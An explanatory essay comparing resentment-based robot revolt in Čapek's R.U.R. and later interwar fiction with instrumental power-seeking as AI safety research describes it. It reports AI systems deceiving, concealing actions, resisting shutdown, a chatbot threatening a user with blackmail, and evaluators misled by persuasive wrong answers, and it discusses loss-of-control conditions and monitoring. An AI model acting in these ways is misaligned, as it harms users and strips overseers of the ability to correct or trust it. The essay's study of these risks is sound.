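# Robot revolt from resentment versus power-seeking from instrumental convergence

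## What are the two explanations, and what do their terms mean?

Playwrights, novelists and, more recently, computer scientists have given two different explanations for why machines might turn against the people who made them. In the first, artificial workers develop feelings and then rise against their masters. Its best-known form is a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, known in English as *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923). The second explanation comes from research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) and doesn't require machines to have feelings. A capable machine pursuing a goal could come into conflict with people simply because they could stop it.

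As causal chains, the two look like this:

- The resentment explanation: a made being gains feelings; people wrong it, or it believes that they do; it resents the wrong; it attacks the people it blames.
- The instrumental explanation: a machine has a goal; more power would help it to reach that goal; people could stop it; it acts against them.

Both patterns are familiar from ordinary life. A bookkeeper who believes his manager cheated him out of his job deletes the firm's accounts on his way out. He would have no reason to touch them if he weren't angry. A developer who wants to build a road through a village spends a lot of money to defeat the residents' objections. The developer may be fond of the villagers, and would have been just as content if they had never objected.

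Resentment is a common explanation for the revolt in Čapek's play. Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City, lists among the play's ideas that even "soulless" robots might resent mistreatment and rebel. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, states the instrumental explanation cautiously. A system whose goals conflict with what people intend might give false information, conceal what it does or resist shutdown so that it can keep pursuing those goals. The experts treat a serious loss of control as a hypothesis and note wide disagreement about how likely it is.

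Each explanation depends on conditions that may not hold. Resentment requires a being that can feel and can hold somebody responsible. Instrumental power-seeking requires no feeling, but it does require a machine capable enough to take human interference into account and a goal that more power would help it achieve. If nobody would ever interfere with the machine, it has no reason to act against anyone.

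### The play and the word "robot"

In *R.U.R.*, an island factory makes artificial workers and sells them worldwide because they cost less than people. Helena Glory comes to improve their lot, and the scientist Dr. Gall secretly makes a few hundred of them more human to please her. Ten years after she arrives, the robots are in revolt, and they kill everyone except Alquist, the company's builder. At the end, two robots fall in love, and Alquist sends them out into the world as a new Adam and Eve.

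A robot in Čapek's sense is an artificial worker made of synthetic flesh rather than metal. The factory mixes a chemical substitute for living matter in kneading troughs, prepares livers and brains in vats, and spins nerves and veins in a mill. The robots can pass for people, and Helena at first refuses to believe that the typist she has just met is one.

John Jordan, in The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’*, traces the word to the Czech *robota*, the forced labour of serfs. Dennis Jerz of Seton Hill University translates *robota* as "drudgery" or "servitude" and adds that a *robotnik* is a peasant or serf. In a 1933 newspaper column, partly translated in Blackbird's *Inventing Roboti* (2022), Karel Čapek recalled that he had thought of calling his workers *Laboři* but found it a bit literal, and that his brother Josef suggested *Roboti*. The summary at the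 front of the 1923 English edition gives the meaning only as "worker", which leaves out the compulsion that a worker might resent.

### The terms

A grievance is a wrong, real or believed, and resentment is anger at someone over it. If a bookkeeper believes his manager cheated him, that is his grievance, and his anger at the manager is resentment even if the manager did nothing improper. Resentment needs somebody to blame. A man who loses his job because a flood closes the firm may be miserable and frightened, but he has nobody to resent unless he blames someone for the flood. Resentment is therefore narrower than hostility. A being that fights because it fears for its life, or because it enjoys ruling others, is dangerous without being resentful.

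An agent is a system that chooses its actions according to how well they serve its goals. A person planning a journey is an agent, and a chess program is one in a small way, because it compares possible moves and plays the one most likely to win. A doorbell is not an agent, because it doesn't choose its actions. Engineers also use "AI agent" for a kind of product. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the term means an AI system that carries out complex tasks, uses tools and acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight.

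An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. If a woman buys a train ticket to visit her sister, the visit is her final goal and getting the ticket is an instrumental one. If her sister came to her instead, she would not need the ticket.

People disagree about whether AI systems have goals at all, partly because they disagree about what the word means. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgements of 272 experts, records several views. One participant held that harm comes from human values imprinted on a model and not from any goals of its own. Another thought this too human a picture of agency, and was willing to say that a system "pursues a goal" whenever it carries out harmful actions that people did not intend, however the goal arose. A further comment described a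 system working on a subtask from a checklist it had made itself, as part of a larger job for a person, such as moving a database from one language to another. The commenter counted the subtask as the AI's goal, and as one in conflict with a human goal. In the terms above, the subtask is an instrumental goal, and it came from the machine even though the purpose behind it came from a person. This modest sense of "goal" is probably enough for the instrumental explanation, as long as the system really does select its actions to bring the result about.

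Power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Savings, for example, can pay for a holiday, a lawyer or a new roof, even if the saver hasn't decided which. Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep power, whatever the motive. Most people want money for what it will buy, so for them it is an instrumental goal, while a miser wants the money itself. The robots in *R.U.R.* also seek power. Radius, who has a better brain than the other robots, tells Helena that he wants to be master over people. Power-seeking by a machine therefore doesn't show which explanation is correct. The instrumental explanation is a claim about why the machine seeks power.

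A system is misaligned when its goals or behaviour conflict with what its makers or users intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two examples. In one, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned the wrong lesson from its training. In the other, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. The researchers had rewarded an imperfect stand-in for what they wanted.

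Writers define misalignment differently. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) counts a system as aligned, roughly, if it tries to do what its designers or users want, even if it blunders. The *International AI Safety Report* describes misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) reserve the word for cases where the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. They use "knowingly" very broadly, to include a bias that works like an instinct and a system that training has led to believe that some harmful action is good. These definitions neither require nor rule out malice or feeling.

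### Motive, act and harm

The motive for an act is distinct from the act itself and from the harm it does, though the three are easily confused. A man might saw off a branch that hangs over his fence to spite his neighbour, to let light onto his tomatoes, or because he thinks the tree is his. In every case the act is the same and the neighbour loses the same apples.

A machine can cause harm without a hostile motive, and even without aiming at anything like the result. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI agent that runs a power grid, does not know that a transmission line is due for maintenance, overloads it and causes a power cut. A saboteur could have caused the same power cut, so the harm alone is poor evidence of motive. Hostile words are poor evidence too. An early version of a leading chatbot told one user that it could blackmail, threaten, hack, expose and ruin them, which would sound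 like resentment from a person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes the chatbot as misaligned because nobody intended such output, which leaves open what motive it had, if any.

The same experts list three conditions for a loss of control over AI: the system must have the capabilities to undermine control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must have put it where it has the opportunity. Propensity is the closest of the three to motive, but a system's propensity can be established without knowing the motive behind it. Anyone can observe, for example, that a dog has a propensity to bite postmen without knowing whether it bites from fear or from training. The Report's list of relevant capabilities also describes observable behaviour. Deception, for example, is behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, whether or not the system is conscious.

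### How a language model comes into being

Current arguments about AI motives focus mostly on language models, whose goals, if they have any, come from a training process that no engineer fully controls. Developers first collect a vast amount of text, much of it human writing from the internet. In pre-training, the model predicts how pieces of this text continue, and when it predicts badly, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it, called "weights". After billions or trillions of examples, the result is a base model, which can continue many kinds of writing, including angry letters and robot stories. In post-training, developers make the model more useful by showing it examples of good answers and applying reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The rule that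 assigns the scores is the reward function. Sometimes the scores reflect what human judges prefer; for mathematics and computer code, they can come from an automatic check that the answer is right. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Developers can then turn the model into an agent by adding software that gives it a memory, a web browser or control of a computer, and lets it plan, act, look at the result and act again. A user typically states the agent's goal in ordinary language. No one writes out the model's behaviour line by line at any stage, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that developers cannot fully predict or control what a model will do.

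### Why the motive matters

People who want to prevent a revolt need to know what would cause it, because the cause determines which signs to watch for and which remedies might work. In the first act of *R.U.R.*, a robot now and then flings down whatever it is holding, stands still and gnashes its teeth. The managers call this "Robot's Cramp", consider it a mechanical breakdown and send the robot to the stamping mill. Helena thinks the same behavior shows a soul, and perhaps a sort of revolt. Better manufacturing is the answer if the managers are right, but if Helena is right, sending robots to the stamping mill may give the others a grievance.

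Shah and colleagues similarly sort AI risks by which party, if any, has bad intent. If a user means harm, the developer can restrict access to dangerous capabilities. If the AI system is the adversary, they propose better oversight during training and, in case that fails, monitoring the system and limiting its access, much as a company would with an employee it didn't trust. Ordinary testing helps a great deal against mistakes made without bad intent.

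This scheme does not separate the resentment explanation from the instrumental one. A robot that hated its maker and a machine whose maker was merely in its way would both count as misaligned, and monitoring could help against either. The two explanations differ in what produces the intent. Someone who expects resentment will look for signs of feeling and a history of ill-treatment, and may hope that treating the machine better, or never giving it feelings, would remove the cause. Someone who expects instrumental power-seeking will ask what the system's goal is, how much additional power would help achieve it, and who could interfere. That person will take little reassurance from a machine's good temper, and will try to change its goal or reduce the power within its reach.

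## Why do the robots revolt in R.U.R.?

The human characters in *R.U.R.* argue about why the robots revolted, and when the last man alive asks the robots, they give several reasons. The robots complain that people give orders and do no work, and they say they wanted to live, to rule and to be like their makers. Either side rarely mentions cruelty.

English translations differ in how much of this they include. In David Wyllie's translation of *R.U.R.* (Čapek, 1921), the robots explain themselves in a long scene. Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair's 1923 version has a much shorter scene and leaves out several lines that bear on motive.

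### The robots as young Rossum designed them

Young Rossum, the engineer who turned his uncle's laboratory monsters into a product, wanted the cheapest possible worker, which to him meant the one with the fewest needs. He removed whatever did not directly serve work, such as feeling happy, playing the violin or wanting to go for a walk. Dr. Hallemeier, who heads the factory's institute for robot psychology, tells Helena that robots don't care whether they eat pineapples or straw. Wages would be useless to them because they don't want to buy anything.

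Domin, the general director, wants to convince Helena that his typist, Sulla, is a robot, so he orders another robot, Marius, to take Sulla away and have her cut open. Sulla is willing to go, and to her, death means only that she would stop moving. Marius does not know what pity is. Domin concludes that robots don't cling to life. In the Czech text of Čapek's *R.U.R.*, he adds that they have nothing to cling with, a reason that neither English version quite keeps.

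Robots like these could not resent anything, and they have no ambitions. Shiploads of missionaries, anarchists and Salvation Army members have come to the island to preach to them, but the robots remember every word without acting on it.

The one exception is the fits known as "Robot's Cramp", which occur before anybody has altered the design. Hallemeier mentions them when Helena asks whether robots lack love and *vzdor*, the Czech for "defiance". Ten years later, Dr. Gall examines Radius after an outburst and wonders whether it was *vzdor*, rage or revolt. Wyllie's translation partly preserves this repetition. It uses "courage" in Helena's question, but Hallemeier then says that robots have occasionally shown "some resistance", and Gall later uses "resistance" too. Selver and Playfair's translation loses the repetition because it uses "defiance" in the first scene and "stubbornness" in the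 second.

Nobody in the play finds out what the early fits were. Gall is sure that Radius's outburst was something different. Helena thinks the fits are a sign of a soul, and in the 1923 version only, she also suggests that they are a sort of revolt. If she is right, the robots had begun to change long before Gall altered them. She hears of the fits ten years before the attack, and he started his alterations only three years before it.

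In the 1923 version, Domin also says that old Rossum's artificial living matter "had a raging thirst for life", which would put the cause of the revolt even earlier. The line is absent from both Wyllie's translation and the Czech text, and may come from another edition. It also fits poorly with Domin's claim, a few minutes later, that robots have no interest in life.

### The revolt

By the tenth anniversary of her arrival, Helena has married Domin. His anniversary present to her is a gunboat, the *Ultimus*, which he says is for pleasure trips. No letter or telegram has reached the island for a week. Helena learns from old newspapers that robots in Le Havre have formed a union. Domin later tells her that the union has issued a call to all the robots of the world. He says he ordered the gunboat six months earlier because of "some signs", which he doesn't describe.

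Then the mail boat comes into view on schedule. The managers take this as proof that the revolt has failed, and Hallemeier, who has been drinking, declares that if the timetable is working then so are the laws of God and the universe. But the boat is carrying only bundles of leaflets, and one of the managers remarks that robots are very punctual. In the leaflet, the robots call man their enemy and a parasite, claim to be stronger and more intelligent, and order one another to kill every man and woman. Robots have already taken the gunboat and surrounded the house. A factory whistle sounds a little before noon, and Domin realises that it is the signal to attack.

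The managers electrify the garden fence and wait. When the robots capture the power station, the current fails, and the robots come in through the doors and windows and kill everybody except Alquist.

### Whom the managers blame

While they wait, the people in the house argue about whose fault it is. Gall confesses first. Three years earlier, he secretly began changing the robots' character, chiefly what he calls their irritability. He says they have stopped being machines, know their own strength, and hate mankind. He admits he had foreseen something like this.

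Gall claims the experiment was his own, but Helena interrupts to say she begged him for years to do it. She was afraid the robots might come to hate people, and thought they couldn't hate so much if they were a little more human and could understand the people around them. Domin answers that nobody can hate man as much as man. Helena had assumed the robots would hate people because they were too different from them, but in Domin's view the danger came from making them more alike.

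Busman, the commercial director, dismisses Gall's confession because Gall altered only a few hundred robots, about one in every million, which Busman considers of no practical importance. He says the real cause is that the company made too many robots, and that a revolt was bound to happen once they were stronger than people. He argues that the managers could not have held back, because demand governs production and every greedy little order contributed to the disaster. He adds that people usually console themselves by looking for someone to blame.

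Busman's colleagues find his objection convincing, but a few hundred robots are enough if they are the leaders, and the summary printed with the 1923 version of the play calls them "ringleaders". Radius, whom Gall made with an unusually large brain, commands the attack on the house. Gall's best robot, Damon, went to a firm in Le Havre, where the robots formed their first union, and in the last act he speaks for the robots' government. The play never states that Damon started the revolt, but it hints at this fairly strongly. Selver and Playfair removed Damon and gave his part in the last act to Radius, so their version lacks this clue and makes Busman's objection look stronger than it should.

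The robots' numbers also don't explain their motive. Three hundred million robots with no wishes would keep working. Busman assumes that whoever is stronger will want to rule. That is a fair guess about people, but it needs an argument when applied to beings designed to want nothing.

Gall also blames European politics. The first uprising in the story is by human workers, who began smashing the robots that had taken their jobs. People armed the robots against the workers, and the robots killed a great many of them. Governments then bought robots as soldiers. The newspaper with the news from Le Havre also reports that robot soldiers in a Balkan war have massacred more than seven hundred thousand people on their commander's orders. Helena points out that people gave the order. The 1923 version adds a rebellion in Madrid, where robot infantry fire on a crowd, killing or wounding nine thousand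 people.

These killings are not evidence of resentment or ambition, because the robots were following their commanders' orders. The wars gave them weapons, training and practice at slaughter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three conditions for a loss of control: capabilities, opportunity and propensity. The numbers Busman cites and the armies Gall cites account for the robots' capabilities and opportunity. Only Gall's alteration of the robots is offered as a source of their propensity.

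Alquist blames science, technology, Domin, himself, and above all the shareholders, who cared only about their dividends. He thinks the robots had ruined mankind before they attacked it. With nothing left to do, people have stopped having children, and week after week the newspapers report no births. Oddly, nobody in the house asks why the robots attacked instead of waiting for mankind to die out.

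### What Radius wants

Radius is the only rebellious robot whom anyone questions before the attack on the house. Helena has placed him in the factory library, where he works, so that he can read everything and show the world that robots are the equals of people. On the morning of the anniversary he has an outburst and smashes some statues. (Wyllie translates the Czech word *sochy* as "moulds", but it means "statues".) A robot who has had a fit must be destroyed, so Helena sends for him, hoping to save him.

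Helena asks Radius why he hates people. In both English versions he answers that people are not as capable as robots, that robots *can* do everything, and that people only give orders and talk. In Czech he says "Roboti dělají všechno" (robots *do* everything). The English sentence is a boast about ability, while the Czech one could also be a complaint that robots do all the work. Čapek had another verb for ability, which Radius uses at the end of the scene when he says "Já dovedu všechno" (I can do everything). Still, the Czech Radius also tells Helena that people are less capable than robots, so the translators didn't invent his contempt.

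That contempt comes from the factory. Radius judges people by the standard to which they built him, and they don't meet it. When Domin explains to Helena how young Rossum simplified the human being, he calls joy, the violin and going for walks *zbytečné*, superfluous. Radius tells Helena that people make superfluous words, and when Gall pricks Radius's hand with a needle to test his reflexes, Radius tells Gall that he does superfluous things.

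Helena then asks him whether anyone has harmed him. This is the best test of resentment in the play, because it invites him to name a grievance. He replies only that she is making words. The question and reply are in the Czech text and Wyllie's translation, but not in Selver and Playfair's.

Radius then tells Helena that he wants no master. She promises that nobody would give him orders and that he would be just like people, but he answers that he wants to be master of others. When she suggests putting him in charge of many robots as their teacher, he says he wants to be master of people. If servitude were his only complaint, he would have accepted her first offer, of equality. The 1923 version lacks that offer, and Radius goes straight from wanting no master to wanting to be one. His word for master is *pán*, which Domin used in the opening scene when he promised that man would be lord of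 creation.

Radius is strangely careless of his own life at this point, and would apparently rather be ground up than keep working for people. In the Czech text and the 1923 version, he asks Helena to send him to the stamping mill, while in Wyllie's version he only remarks that he will be sent there. In Selver and Playfair's text, Gall then describes the mill to him in detail until his heart flutters and he sweats with fear. In the Czech scene, Gall only checks his pupils, pricks his hand and lets him go.

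Helena's kindness makes no difference to Radius. She writes a note that saves him from the stamping mill, and later stops one of the managers from shooting him as he stands at the head of the crowd outside, but the robots he leads still kill her.

In Wyllie's translation of Čapek, Radius gives a further reason in his victory speech. He climbs onto the barricade and announces that the world belongs to the strongest, and that "Who wishes to live must dominate." He now treats power as a means of staying alive, no longer as something he wants for itself. This is the closest any robot comes to the instrumental explanation, though it is odd coming from Radius, who had been ready to die that morning. He then claims the stars and the universe too, which seems more than survival requires. In the 1923 version, he declares only that man's power has fallen and that the rule of the robots has begun.

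### The robots' own account

A year later the robots need Alquist's help, because Helena burned the only instructions for making more of them. A committee comes to his laboratory, and he asks them why they destroyed mankind. In Wyllie's translation five or six robots reply, and they don't agree:

- One says that they wanted to be like people, and to become people.
- Radius says that they wanted to live, that they were more capable, and that they had learned everything.
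- A third says, "You gave us weapons", and that they had to become the masters.
- Another says that they had seen the mistakes people made.
- Damon says that to be like people one must kill and dominate, and tells Alquist to read the history books.

Damon gives the most surprising answer. Helena had hoped that robots who were more like people would hate them less, but Damon says the robots killed people *in order* to be like them. He learned what people are from what they had written about themselves. In the opening scene of the Czech text, Hallemeier says that robots lack will, passions, history and soul. Ironically, by the last act they have read their makers' history and begun their own with a massacre. Wyllie's English hides this irony by turning "history" into "hopes", and Selver and Playfair leave the word out.

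The robots on the committee also say they have changed. One says that they used to be machines but that pain and horror have made them something else, and another finishes the thought by saying they have gained a soul. Another describes moments when something enters them and they have thoughts that are not their own. The robots also call people their fathers.

The robots do not say whose pain they mean or when they felt it, so this may not be an account of suffering under human masters. Gall's work on nerves for pain could be part of it, and so could the past year, in which they have watched their machines produce lumps of dead flesh and understood that they will die out. If the soul came during that year, it cannot have caused the revolt.

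Selver and Playfair's version of the scene leaves out the wish to live, the weapons, the pain and the soul. Radius says instead that the robots had learned everything and could do everything, and that "It had to be." Another robot adds that they had to become the masters. Damon's remark about history survives, but Radius says it. Someone who knew only this version would find the robots more purely ambitious, and would have less reason to connect their revolt with anything they had suffered.

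### How much of this is resentment?

The robots have plenty to resent. People buy and sell them and scrap them when they malfunction, and Domin is prepared to have one dissected to win an argument. Helena, who has come to the island on behalf of a league for the robots' protection, makes an indignant speech about their treatment and calls them her brothers. The speech is the play's fullest statement of the robots' grievance, but she makes it to the managers, whom she has mistaken for robots, and no robot repeats it.

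The robots do express some grievance. Radius objects to having a master and to people who only give orders. "Parasite" in the leaflet is both an insult and an accusation of living off others. In the last act, one robot reproaches Alquist because people made them unable to breed. In the 1923 version, the robot says more bluntly, "You made us sterile." That is a real wrong, and a terrible one from the robots' point of view, but none of them mentions it until the revolt is over and they are facing extinction.

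Radius shows more ambition than resentment. He wants to rule people even after Helena has offered him freedom, and on the barricade he celebrates domination without naming any injury that it avenges. The talk of the robots' hatred comes mostly from Helena and Gall. In Wyllie's translation no robot says that he hates anyone, although Radius doesn't deny it when Helena tells him that he does. The motives he states are contempt for the useless and a wish to be master. He may well feel resentment too, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient to explain what he does. His desire to rule would remain without it, and he was not interested in freedom, which should have eased it.

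Gall once imagines a robot with a real grudge. He has made a beautiful robot, named after Helena, that walks about in a daze and is no good for work. He thinks that if she woke for a moment she would scream with horror and perhaps kill him for creating her. In the last act she wakes and falls in love with the robot Primus, and each is ready to die for the other. Gall made both of them by his new method, and the same kind of alteration produced Radius, who wants to be master of people. This suggests that Gall gave his robots the capacity to want things, and that what they came to want depended on something else, which in Radius's case may have been the library.

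It is much less clear why the other robots rebelled, the hundreds of millions whom Gall never altered. The leaflet consists largely of orders, including detailed instructions to carry out at the signal, and the crowd outside the house stands in silence until the signal comes. Most of the robots may have rebelled for the same reason they had worked and fought, which is that someone told them to. Čapek leaves open why they would obey Radius and the union over their owners.

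### Two readings, and Čapek's own

The word "robot" suggests reading the play as a revolt of labour, and Čapek gives this reading a good deal of support. The robots form a union and denounce people who live off the work of others. Their leaflet opens with an appeal to the robots of the world, which clearly echoes the call to workers at the end of the *Communist Manifesto*. They spare Alquist because he works with his hands. The Czech line about robots who do everything fits this reading better than either of its translations.

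The revolt is hard to read as a labour uprising because human labourers are among the victims. The robots took their jobs, shot them when they protested, and have now killed them along with the shareholders. The robots also lack the usual aims of a labour movement. They don't ask for wages or rest, and they lengthen the working day after their victory.

Kamila Kinyon (1999), in *The Phenomenology of Robots*, reads the play through the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel's account of master and slave. In that account, two self-aware beings fight because each wants the other to recognise him. The one who fears death gives in and becomes the slave, but he then learns what he is through fear and labour, while the master grows dependent on him. Much in the play fits this. The people have become idle and helpless. Sulla does not know what death is at the beginning, but in the last act Damon draws back when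 Alquist picks him for dissection. After submitting to it, he staggers out bleeding and cries that it is better to be alive. The reading makes sense of the claim that pain and horror gave the robots souls, and it treats the revolt as a struggle over standing rather than resentment over a particular injury. It explains the massacre less well, because a dead master can't recognise anybody and Radius isn't interested when Helena offers to treat him as an equal.

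Čapek declined to pick a cause for the revolt. After London critics debated the play's meaning in 1923, he replied in the *Saturday Review* that July that he had been more interested in the people than in the robots. He had wanted to show a conflict in which every side has some truth. Domin is right that technology frees people from drudgery, Alquist is right that it demoralises them, Busman is right about the needs of industry, and Helena is right to be afraid. The robots who revolt against them are, it appears, right as well. That comes close to granting the robots a grievance, but Čapek described their opponents as idealists rather than tyrants.

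Čapek was much firmer about what sort of being could rebel. In a June 1935 column in the newspaper *Lidové noviny*, prompted in part by news of a Moscow film about mechanical robots, he protested that his own robots came from chemistry and were never made of sheet metal and cogwheels. He rejected with horror the idea that anything like life, love or rebellion could awaken in such a machine. By then, other writers and film-makers had been portraying metal robots for years, and some of those robots rebelled.

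## Did the other rebel machines of the interwar years share that motive?

Čapek's robots rebelled out of contempt, ambition and some resentment, but not all the dangerous machines that came after them shared those motives. In some stories and films of the 1920s and 1930s, the machines have no wishes of their own because a person controls them. In others, a machine attacks people who have done it no harm. Čapek himself later wrote a novel in which the rebels want more coastline and assure people that they bear them no ill will.

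A handful of works can't show how common any motive was. *Why Do Robots Rebel?*, an essay on the robot's labour history, describes how the robot went from representing workers' revolution in the early 1920s to representing technological unemployment by the 1930s. We can't infer from this change why the rebel machines revolted, because a robot can put people out of work without rebelling.

### Machines that people direct

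Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927) has probably the best-known metal robot of the period. Joh Fredersen rules a city whose workers live underground and tend its machines. The inventor Rotwang has built a robot in the shape of a woman, and Fredersen tells him to give it the face of Maria, who preaches patience to the workers, so that it can discredit her. But Rotwang plans to use the robot to ruin Fredersen, whom he has never forgiven for marrying the woman he loved. Disguised as Maria, the robot urges the workers to smash the machines. They do, which floods the underground city while their children are still in it.

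Only the human characters in the film are resentful. The workers resent the way they live, and Rotwang, who built the robot, resents Fredersen. The robot carries out Rotwang's plan.

The Moscow film that prompted Čapek's column of 1935 may be a similar case. Čapek, who had only read about the film, describes mechanical robots "driven by electromagnetic waves" trampling the world underfoot, and somebody has to send those waves. He doesn't name the film, but it was probably *Loss of Sensation* (1935), in which an engineer invents robots to relieve workers of drudgery, the army turns them on strikers, and the workers eventually get controls of their own. If so, Čapek's protest against rebellious machinery was partly misplaced, because these robots never develop a will of their own. Their killings, like those by the robot soldiers in *R.U.R.*, have to be explained by what the people in command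 wanted.

### A mind without feelings

Fictional machines killed out of anger before *R.U.R.* A timeline from UC Santa Barbara lists Ambrose Bierce's story "Moxon's Master" under 1893, nearly thirty years before the play. In it, an artificial chess-player kills its maker just after he beats it at chess.

The rebel machine in Edmond Hamilton's *The Metal Giants* (1926), a *Weird Tales* story, has no anger. Detmold, a scientist who has lost his university post, retires to a farmhouse near the town of Stockton to perfect an artificial brain of metal. He gives it eyes, an ear and two flexible arms, and teaches it to read, starting with children's picture books, and to repeat his experiments. One day it succeeds in an experiment at which he had always failed. Detmold decides that he has built a mind greater than man's, "untroubled by love and hate and fear and joy and sorrow".

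Detmold is guessing about the brain's feelings, because he has no way to ask it anything. It has never answered any of the countless written messages he has held up for it to see. He has observed that it reads any scientific work with unvarying attention but refuses fiction and poetry.

Then Detmold falls ill and spends more than a month in a Pittsburgh hospital. When he comes home, the brain and many of his tools are gone. He finds it in a clearing deep in the hills, floating a few inches above the ground among machines it has built. One of them sucks metal out of ordinary earth. When the brain notices Detmold, it releases a yellow gas that dissolves some of the bones in his left hand. Over the next two weeks it builds at least twenty walking metal giants and moves them to within a few miles of Stockton, which it then destroys.

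Much of this fits the instrumental explanation. Tools, metal and giant servants would help with almost any large project, and a man who has discovered the clearing might interfere. Hamilton even has the brain guard against a revolt by the giants. Detmold thinks it learned from his mistake and, though it gave them some intelligence, kept them dependent on its commands.

The diary never says what the brain is trying to achieve. Detmold fears that its work will lead to a metal horde sweeping over the earth and perhaps on to other planets, but he doesn't say what the work is for. The attack on Stockton is particularly hard to explain, because nobody there knows that the brain exists, and Detmold is sure that nobody would believe him if he told them. A mind without love has one less reason to spare people, but it still needs a reason to attack them. Hamilton seems to treat the lack of feeling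 as a sufficient explanation. In the last part, where Detmold dies victorious, the narrator oddly speaks of atonement for the creature's "evil", even though it supposedly can't hate anybody.

Miles Breuer's novel *Paradise and Iron* (1930) appears to have a related villain. The UC Santa Barbara timeline summarizes it as the story of a robotic brain that coordinates a technological utopia and becomes a tyrant. Such a brain would have an obvious route to power, since people have already put it in charge of everything. But "tyrant" only describes how the brain behaves, and it could be acting out of revenge, ambition or a belief that it is helping.

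The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction places *Paradise and Iron* among early magazine stories that express reservations about automation, and some of those stories involve no revolt. In "The City of the Living Dead" (1930), by Laurence Manning and Fletcher Pratt, people of the future live encased in silver wires that feed them synthetic experiences. In three stories that John W. Campbell published between 1932 and 1935, machines outlive their builders on a dying Earth.

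### *The War with the Newts*

The clearest account of a revolt without hatred is Čapek's *The War with the Newts* (1936), a satirical novel whose rebels are intelligent salamanders. A Dutch sea captain finds them in a bay near Sumatra while looking for pearls. Businessmen breed the salamanders, which walk on two legs and have hands, and sell them all over the world as underwater labourers. Governments then arm them to defend their countries' coasts.

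Everyone expects to lose out if they stop arming and employing the newts. The French minister for marine affairs tells parliament that France has an underwater arsenal every twenty-four kilometres on average, Italy every twenty and Germany every eighteen, so France must go on arming its newts. A pamphleteer who signs himself X begs the world to stop feeding, employing and arming them. Writers in the business pages reply that farmers would be ruined without the demand for newt fodder, and the trade unions accuse him of wanting to take bread from the workers.

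Then, one November night, an explosion tears open the coast of Louisiana. The governor receives a telegram from somebody called Chief Salamander, who offers condolences for the deaths and says he tried to miss the cities. After two more coasts break open, in China and West Africa, Chief Salamander explains on the radio that the newts can live only in shallow water and have run out of it. They intend to demolish the continents and fill in the deep sea with the rubble, which will make the world's coastline five times as long. They say that people may move to the hills, which the newts will demolish last, and promise at least fourteen days' notice before each demolition.

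Chief Salamander tells his listeners, "We wish you no harm, but there are too many of us." He thanks them for their explosives, which have proved their worth, and invites them to collaborate.

So Čapek did write a revolt in which the rebels need the land people live on. People die because they are in the way, or because they try to stop the work. When a British gunboat tries to destroy the newts' radio equipment, the newts sink the gunboat. They sink a ship that refuses to deliver explosives, then four grain ships when Britain doesn't lift its ban on such deliveries. When Britain stops all supplies, they blockade the British Isles. The British pour bacteria, petroleum and acid into the Thames, and the newts respond by releasing poison gas along a hundred miles of coast. Each attack either secures something the newts need or deters interference.

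The peace conference provides even better evidence. The newts send human lawyers, who offer to buy the continents with gold extracted from seawater. The conference instead offers the newts large loans to build new islands, and sovereignty over those islands, if they leave densely populated land alone. One of the lawyers, Dr. Carvalho, replies that demolition is far quicker and cheaper than construction, and that his clients urgently need new bays. Newts bent on revenge would hardly have offered to pay, and these newts would apparently have left the continents standing if building new coast had been cheaper.

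#### Do the newts have a grudge?

The newts would have good reason for resentment. After a clash between newts and a ship's crew on the Coconut Isles, a British gunboat fires into a crowd of newts dancing on the beach and then shells the surrounding sea for six hours, killing thousands. In Normandy, where the newts have acquired a taste for apples and their employers won't supply any, villagers shoot them for robbing the orchards. After X's pamphlet appears, people throw stones at any newt that shows its head during the day.

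*Before the Flood*, an essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books, connects these wrongs with the war, describing newts that "strike back" after years of murder, enslavement and exploitation. The order of events is right, but the novel offers little evidence that the wrongs caused the war. Chief Salamander doesn't complain about the killings or the trade. He comes closest when he remarks that the newts are everywhere because people wanted them and distributed them over the entire world, and he says this to explain why people must now put up with them. Čapek also writes that the newts showed no sign of protest or attempted retaliation in response to the stone-throwing, and his crowds hate them all the more for staying out of sight.

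The newts do hit back when attacked directly. Near Coutances, local boys corner one against a barn and throw bricks at him, and he throws a grenade that kills him and three of the boys. When a French cruiser sets off coloured rockets to impress the public, the newts sink it, and the minister concludes that they mistook the display for an attack and wanted to defend themselves. Frightened animals with modern weapons could do both without resenting anyone. The Normandy trouble also ends as soon as the government starts dumping apples in the sea, which probably wouldn't have satisfied newts with a lasting grievance.

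Silence is weak evidence, especially in a book that describes the newts almost entirely from outside, through newspapers, official statements and rumours. The text doesn't rule out a secret hatred. But in the last chapter, Čapek has "the author" discuss the ending with his inner voice, and the author says the newts only want more shoreline where they can live and lay their eggs.

#### Can anyone believe Chief Salamander?

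He has good reasons to sound friendly. He assures Britain and France of his unshakeable friendship in the same broadcast that threatens to sink four British grain ships. At the conference, his lawyers deny that the newts caused the explosion in West Africa, although he has already admitted it on the radio. Aggressors who said they only needed room to live were also familiar in 1936. Čapek makes the resemblance obvious earlier in the novel, when German newspapers demand new "living room" for Germany's allegedly superior newts. CAPONEU, a research project on the political novel, treats the book as a transparent allegory of the politics of its time.

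In the last chapter the author also reveals, in brackets, that Chief Salamander is really a man named Andreas Schultze, who served as a non-commissioned officer somewhere in the Great War. This must be an allusion to Hitler, and it makes the newts' motive less clear. If a human conqueror leads them, their need for coastline could be partly his pretext, much as Rotwang's private revenge lies behind the riot in *Metropolis*.

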